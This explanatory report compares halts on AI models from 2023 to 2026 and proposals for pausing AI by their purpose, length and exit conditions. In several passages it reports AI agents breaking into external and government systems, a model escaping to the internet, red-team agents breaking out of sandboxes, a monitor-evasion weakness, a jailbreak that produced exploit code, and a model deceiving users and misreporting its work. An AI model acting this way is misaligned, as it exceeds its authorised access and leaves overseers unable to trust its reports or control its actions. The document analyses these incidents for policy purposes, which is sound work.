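Governments and developers have also held back whole AI models, usually for a few weeks. In 2023 Italy kept ChatGPT offline for four weeks, and in 2026 US export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Two of OpenAI's own pauses in training were shorter. These halts ended far sooner than the freezes on licences, but hardly any began with an announced length or a clear condition for ending.

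### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that nothing kept young children from using ChatGPT. In response, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

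The order had no end date, but within two weeks the Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and ask users their age. It also had to let people correct or delete false statements about themselves and opt out of having their data used for training. The Garante set later deadlines for a public information campaign and a full age verification system. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April.

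The Garante's halt on ChatGPT had a clearer exit condition than any later halt on an AI model. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had added a data deletion form to its website, and the company could build one quickly. The Garante also let ChatGPT return while OpenAI was still working on age verification, so the slowest task did not delay the return. The regulator did not try to decide whether ChatGPT was safe more broadly, which would have taken much longer.

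The suspension probably did Italians little harm. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that programmers in Italy produced about half as much code in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools to bypass such blocks. People can easily evade a national halt when the same service is still available in other countries.

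The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. The dispute long outlasted the suspension, but it was not mission creep because it concerned a penalty for past conduct.

### The US order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes the order's review process for new models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely. After that, the order envisages a release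 to "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and the government, before any public release.

The review is voluntary. A developer that refuses faces no penalty, although Levi and colleagues warn that refusing might make government contracts harder to win. The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If officials have not finished after 30 days, the developer can go ahead. But the 30-day limit covers only the government's own access, and widening a release from trusted partners to the public could take much longer.

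Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the tests. The government's first major intervention came well before that deadline and did not use the new review.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

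The directive applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone on the first evening, including the many users the directive did not cover.

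Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company later established that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The blogger thezvi adds in *AI #173* that officials telephoned Dario Amodei and complained that he did not take the matter seriously enough. Amodei had tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down.

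Anthropic's main factual objection was that other models could do the same things without a jailbreak, and its later tests supported this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could write the exploit, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated the test.

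The company also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to every jailbreak, so withdrawing every model with a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This argument is strong because a regulator who demanded a model without any jailbreaks would be setting an exit condition that no developer could meet, much like the 2023 open letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

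In the government's defence, officials did not have Anthropic's test results on 12 June, and the company's models had hundreds of millions of users. A halt of a few days while testers tried Amazon's prompts on other models would have been easy to justify, but eighteen days is harder, because Anthropic had said on the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Export controls were also a poor match for the danger, since a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one.

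During the halt, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how much more often.

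The 99% figure measures protection against a single technique, which gave users nothing they could not get from other models, so it is a poor measure of how much safer the public became. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department that sent the directive had its own experts who could have advised against it, or at least recommended a much shorter halt.

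On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. Anthropic's own list of promises also included early access for government testers and computing power for their research.

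Some of these promises had little to do with Amazon's report. Wanting help with future standards would not have justified switching off Fable 5 on 12 June, so the government's purpose had shifted somewhat by the test used for earlier moratoria. But the shift may not have lengthened the halt. Anthropic described its commitments as partly existing work and partly new proposals, and its engineers needed some of the time to build the classifier.

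The episode also showed that the clause in the June order denying any licensing power gave developers little protection, because it limits only what officials can do under that order. The Commerce Department acted under its separate power over exports. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to offer its newest models to foreigners, which in practice made the models unavailable to everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic did not object in principle to such a power, but wanted Congress to create it by statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

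Since then, the government and developers have relied more on requests and voluntary notice. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request. In August the company voluntarily told the administration that it would delay a later model, Astra. In September companies signed broader voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That month Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

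An official's request does less damage than an order that cuts off every customer overnight, but the official doesn't have to publish a reason or an end date. The restriction could therefore become as hard to challenge as the EU's unofficial halt on GM products.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything as capable. This was a staged release rather than a complete halt, although the model never reached the later stages.

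The public instead got Fable 5 two months later. In the month before its launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on its safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The delay therefore had a concrete engineering goal, and Anthropic did not wait to answer every question about AI and cybersecurity. Meanwhile, the partners could use the Preview for the defensive work that justified giving it to them.

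### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first halt, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company first suspended frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

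On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. The Next Web (2026) reported that it went first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users within days.

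OpenAI used the two-week pause to separate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. That cost will continue after the pause for as long as the monitoring does, much as the guidelines on recombinant DNA outlasted the pause of 1974.

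On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again stopped training its most capable models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). In one case the agents had found developer keys at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

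The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives a different trigger for the pause, a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By OpenAI's count, the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September, about five days before the public heard of it. The pause covered internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, which makes it a rare example of a halt on internal deployment.

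OpenAI resumed frontier training after using teams of AI agents to test whether they could break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. The company fixed these, tightened its network and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause benefited outsiders too.

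Three days after announcing the September halt, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users about its work. The Associated Press (2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

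OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after withholding the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

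These results suggest that OpenAI required a new model to behave roughly as well as the one it was already selling. That is a reasonable minimum, since a release that meets it should not make behaviour much worse overall. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of misreporting, and leaving out obstacles is a form of misreporting, so the new model had solved only part of the problem. OpenAI had never published the score a model needed, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the standard had changed.

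Withholding the model was also less expensive for OpenAI than a general halt would have been, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic's delays in training

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connects the pause with two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models. The company also reassigned staff to security work and set exit criteria that each team had to meet.

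The public learned of this pause only at the start of September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By then Anthropic had probably stopped some of its own training. The statement and the pause are compatible, because the pause was meant for installing safeguards. But a reader in August would have thought that only OpenAI was pausing.

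In November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pre-training for at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay a precaution, and Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that no particular security breach had prompted it. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it wanted more time to work on security and on alignment, which is making models behave as people intend. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as wanting the company to meet "a higher standard of safety".

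Anthropic's delay had an announced minimum of six weeks and began before any accident. Anthropic can extend it if the work has not produced good enough results by January, but it has not published a standard for judging them. The 2023 letter's call for a pause of "at least six months" had the same weakness.

Anthropic also postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It delayed the full internal deployment of another model for further testing, and it will try a 14-day wait before using new advanced models to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

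### Pause clauses in company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Their safety frameworks generally require them to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model with such an ability until it has suitable safeguards. At the highest levels of danger, they may also have to stop developing the model.

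OpenAI's delay of Astra in August is the clearest case of such a clause taking effect. Tests suggested that a model had crossed a threshold in a published policy, and the company slowed down as the policy required. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's other pauses followed an agent's misbehaviour, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its instructions and misreporting its work. A framework based on what a model can do may not cover a model that does things it was told not to do. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework and said it would revise the framework.

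A company can also rewrite its own promise. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, ranked models by AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had described which abilities would count as the fourth level but had not published the detailed tests for warning signs that it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

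In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer stopped while others continued, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Since 2025, a related clause in OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

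The argument is reasonable for a pause of a year or more but much weaker for one of a few weeks. Anthropic's conduct supports this distinction, since it paused some training within six months of dropping the promise and delayed pre-training a few months later. Amodei noted that six weeks is a significant delay when the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, but Anthropic evidently thought the delay was acceptable.

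A promise still has some value that a voluntary decision lacks, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with what it said it would do, and employees can object if the two differ. The remaining commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is much looser. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but nobody else can tell what evidence would change his mind.

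### Terms, endings and lessons

The table compares the main episodes. It leaves out GPT-5.6, which had no comparable public terms.

| Halt | Stated purpose | Announced term | Actual length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Protect personal data and children | None | 4 weeks | A published list of measures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Let defenders repair software first | None | No general release; Fable 5 followed after 2 months | Adequate safeguards for models of this kind |
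| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security, after a reported jailbreak | None | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for some Mythos 5 users | None given at the start |
| OpenAI training, July to August 2026 | Secure research systems and extend monitoring | None | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Guard against critical hacking ability | None | 27 days | Safeguards required by OpenAI's framework |
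| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Install monitoring and secure test systems | None before it ended | Several weeks | Not published |
| OpenAI training and internal use, September 2026 | Add safeguards | None | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in the safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Keep the model within its instructions and honest about its work | None | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days | OpenAI's internal safety bar |
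| Anthropic pre-training, November 2026 | Improve security and alignment | At least 6 weeks | Still in force in early December | Good enough progress, in Anthropic's judgement |

Only Anthropic's latest delay had a publicly known term, and that term was a minimum. The pauses did not last long despite lacking end dates, probably because the companies lost sales or fell behind rivals while they waited. A developer that prolongs its own pause bears most of the resulting losses, unlike officials who renew a freeze on home health agencies, who bear none of the agencies' losses. The greater danger with voluntary pauses may therefore be that they end too early.

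OpenAI's two pauses in training give some support to this worry. The company spent the summer pause securing its research systems, yet in September a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. Either the first pause ended too soon or the tests for ending it were too weak. In the second pause, OpenAI had agents attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found, which was a much better test. This kind of testing also suits a short pause, because engineers can find a weakness, fix it and try again.

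The evidence that the repairs worked comes mainly from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but as of October they had not verified this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

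Developers learned less about why their models misbehave. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning", continuing to believe it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's agents had been seeking higher scores rather than following a long-term plan. These findings are useful, but they came from reviewing the incidents, which does not obviously require a halt. Correcting the behaviour is harder, as the mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra show.

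The Fable 5 withdrawal produced the least new knowledge relative to the disruption it caused. Its central finding, that weaker models could do the same work, required only a few tests. The withdrawal did lead Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to start drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily people could find and use it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low, and officials with an agreed threshold might have left the model on sale.

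None of the developers' pauses clearly changed purpose. Some expanded in scope, but the added activities posed the same danger of agents escaping control. OpenAI's second pause, for example, extended to the internal use of frontier models. Repeated pauses could still add up to a long restriction, even if each ended on time. OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, each time after a new incident, and it expects to pause again.

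If Anthropic extends the delay in January because its security work is unfinished, the extension would serve the purpose it announced in November. If it extends the delay because a rival has also stopped, or to put pressure on Congress, it will need to state that new reason.

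## Proposed pauses compared: purpose, length and ending

By December 2026 politicians, company leaders and researchers had proposed several plans to slow or pause AI, most for a similar reason. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people may lose the ability to follow or control it. The plans differ much more in how a restriction would end. One would end each pause after 60 to 90 days, another once a new government department had hired its staff, and a third when people could monitor models well enough.

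### Plans from 2023 to 2025

The open letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop immediately. Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that a developer pause some of its research only if one of its models failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer would tell the others, who would pause related work. They would analyse the danger, add safeguards and resume once they met certain safety thresholds. Unlike the letter, this plan tied both the start and the end of a pause to findings. But Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to stop together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are still legally difficult and would need government support.

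*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues published in 2024, covers a much longer period. Its first phase aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In later phases, governments would build a stable system of international oversight, and scientists would learn to make powerful AI that people can control. Twenty years is longer than any delay in the table of Bostrom's results, though Bostrom's calculations left out future generations. The 20-year figure is a target for how long the first measures should hold, not a date when they should lapse.

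In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, drafted an international treaty that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes three of its conditions for ending the limits: an "established consensus" that methods of aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Requiring all three would make the limits last longer. If each condition had an even chance of being met within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of all three being met by then would be one in eight.

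### Amodei's waiting period and power to halt

In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compared trying to solve alignment with the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study such behaviour directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. As in Bostrom's and Gan's models, the benefit of a pause depends on how fast the research goes.

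At the end of November, Amodei outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the last as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models.

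The speed limit, the most precise of these ideas, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study the model before the cycle continued. Anthropic's 14-day version exempts safety work, and the company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

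In effect, this is a short moratorium on one internal use of each new model, and it would usually end on a fixed date. It would also limit the speed of self-improvement. Even if each model helped build the next and building took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26. Four generations a year is still fast, and Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Developers could also keep using older models for research during each wait.

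Two details of the speed limit could let developers avoid it or regulators prolong it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the legal wait would apply to a "much more capable" model. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. A qualified agency could also extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Medicare officials used a similar power to renew a six-month freeze on home health agencies ten times. A law would therefore need to specify which findings justify an extension and how many extensions the agency may order.

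Amodei also wants the government to be able to halt a model altogether. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises this as a power to block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. Such a process would address Anthropic's complaint about the unexplained order against Fable 5.

The Business Times' *Beyond our control* describes these halts as temporary, but the term "unacceptable risk" doesn't specify how long they should last. If a halt lasts until officials are satisfied, fear of blame could lead them to prolong it. Congress could reduce this danger by making each halt expire after, say, 90 days unless the agency published new findings.

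### OpenAI's limit on capability

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can oversee what a model is doing.

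Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so progress in alignment would not remove this reason for the limits. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, but no single discovery would end them. Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. This is partly a question of values, like the one that has kept the whaling moratorium in force, so researchers could finish all their safety work without settling it.

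OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI reports weaknesses in this measure that matter for a legal threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on private code.

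The essay also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, and what would happen if a lab broke it. Amodei wants Congress to settle these questions by law, while OpenAI's plan relies on standards that labs agree on among themselves.

The first threshold could lead to a long halt. OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continued, developers would find the condition for passing the threshold harder to meet as they approached it. They would then have strong reasons both to invest in monitoring and to ask for a weaker test.

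### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause some AI work. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so the pause would reach many more developers.

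The proposed pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, requires only that the new regulator be "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The difference could add years to the pause, because a department can start work with many posts vacant, but a large one is hardly ever fully staffed.

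This pause is meant to give a regulator time to prepare, so extending it because the regulator is still unprepared would not be mission creep. But the pause might last a very long time. Even existing agencies took more than three years to finish the policy that ended the 2014 pause on pathogen research. A new department would also need money from Congress, a nominee from the president and a vote in the Senate.

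An administration that disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one opposed to the pause could end it quickly by filling the posts and writing clear but lax rules. A safer exit condition would name a few essential tasks, such as publishing the review process, and let an existing testing body approve models if the department missed a deadline.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems once the pause ended, so they could not return to their current practice. The permanent ban on superintelligence could be a bigger obstacle. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that it also covers any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate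 AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so the bill would seem to outlaw systems that leading labs already use.

This makes the bill's pause more like Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, which led to a phase-out, than like a pause for research. The ban would not be mission creep, because it is in the bill from the start. But a company told that the pause would end once rules were ready might not expect its model to still be illegal after that.

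In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement. The restriction would last "until we have better control", a condition no more precise than the one in the 2023 letter.

The table compares these plans with the treaty that Finke recommends, which the next part explains.

| Proposal | Stated purpose | Term | Exit condition | Default at expiry |
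|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: treaty | Prevent superintelligence before people can control it | None | Consensus on alignment, controls on misuse, a global project | Limits continue until members meet the conditions |
| Amodei: waiting period | Study a new model before it helps build the next | 60 to 90 days for each model | The date, unless an agency extends it | Lapses |
| Amodei: government halt | Stop a model with unacceptable risk | Temporary, no set length | Presumably a finding of acceptable risk | Undefined |
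| OpenAI: capability limit | Keep people in control | None | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Limit continues |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Set up a regulator and write rules | None | Regulator working and rules in place | Pause continues |
| Finke: treaty | Work out when AI development is safe, then make it so | 5 years, possibly 2 more | Agreement on conditions for the next phase | Lapses |

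### Finke's criteria for ending a pause

Lennart Finke's July 2026 paper is about how to end a pause, a question most proposals leave until last. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model. The cap would slow AI without stopping it, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. The countries would raise the cap in steps as they met certain conditions, much as in the speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

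Finke looked for precedents in treaties ranging from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, to the Paris Agreement on climate. None named a finding or achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mostly provided for a member that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. Some had fixed terms that members could then extend, such as the 15-year term of the START treaty on nuclear weapons. Others had no end date but allowed members to withdraw.

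An AI treaty with a real exit condition would therefore be new. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when developers and governments have dealt with the risks, even if companies try to meet it by other means or someone tries to keep the limits in place.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that it has been met, from evidence that all members trust.
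- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a country whose view of AI changes still has a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The grades are Finke's own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so all members must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
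| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking largely decides the result. Suppose a high grade is worth two points, a medium grade one and a low grade none. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed date comes first with five points, and progress in preparedness gets four. If the criteria have weights of four, three, two and one in Finke's order, preparedness wins by 13 points to nine. Countries that fear one another's cheating more than they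 fear AI might give verifiability more weight and prefer the fixed date.

#### A date or a finding

A fixed end date is easy to verify but tracks risk poorly, because it arrives whether or not researchers have learned anything. Finke adds that a date can increase the danger. Developers who expect a limit to end can spend the last months buying chips and planning large training runs, and companies know when to lobby against renewal. To prevent a rush at the end, officials would have to restrict these preparations too, which would widen the moratorium.

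A pause could end once preparedness has improved enough, where preparedness covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand harms such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. Because the purpose of the pause is to improve preparedness, an exit condition that measured it well would end the pause at about the right time. But people who agree on the goal may still disagree about whether it has been met.

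Finke considers several ways to make preparedness easier to judge. Treaty members could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the treaty. But governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would dislike having to obey it. Members could instead ask the council to judge whether specific problems had been solved, as with the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A condition that required a mathematical proof that an AI system meets a given requirement would be much easier to verify, because computers can check such proofs, but many developers treat provably safe AI as unachievable.

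They could also require a model to survive attacks by paid testers. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have relaxed its limits after too easy a test. A treaty should specify how many people attack a model, for how long and for what rewards, and let them continue after the official test has ended.

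A third version would require researchers to explain a model's outputs by listing all the concepts it uses internally. This cannot yet serve as a condition because researchers do not agree on a precise enough definition of success.

One advantage of using the number of AI incidents as a condition for lifting the limits is that people can count them. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A year with few incidents under the limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without them. Finke's medium grade for accuracy therefore seems generous.

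The global project has a different weakness. If the limits could not end until a particular country joined, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

#### Five years, then perhaps two

Finke would impose limits now and write the exit conditions later. A new organisation would spend five years proposing conditions that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

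The idea comes partly from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to research the problem before they agreed on binding cuts. But AI moves too fast to postpone the limits as well as the conditions. Seeing how safety research progresses under the limits might also help members write better conditions. Requiring members' agreement is meant to protect them from an organisation that is too strict or too lax.

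This is the most carefully reasoned exit in any of the plans, but a government that wanted the limits to end could refuse every proposed condition, vote against the extension and wait for the treaty to lapse. Finke suggests that agreement by a chosen group of members might be enough, which would help if the reluctant government were not in the group. Members could also agree at the start on rough conditions that would apply if they could not agree on better ones by year five. These would be less accurate than Finke wants, but no government could remove them by stalling.

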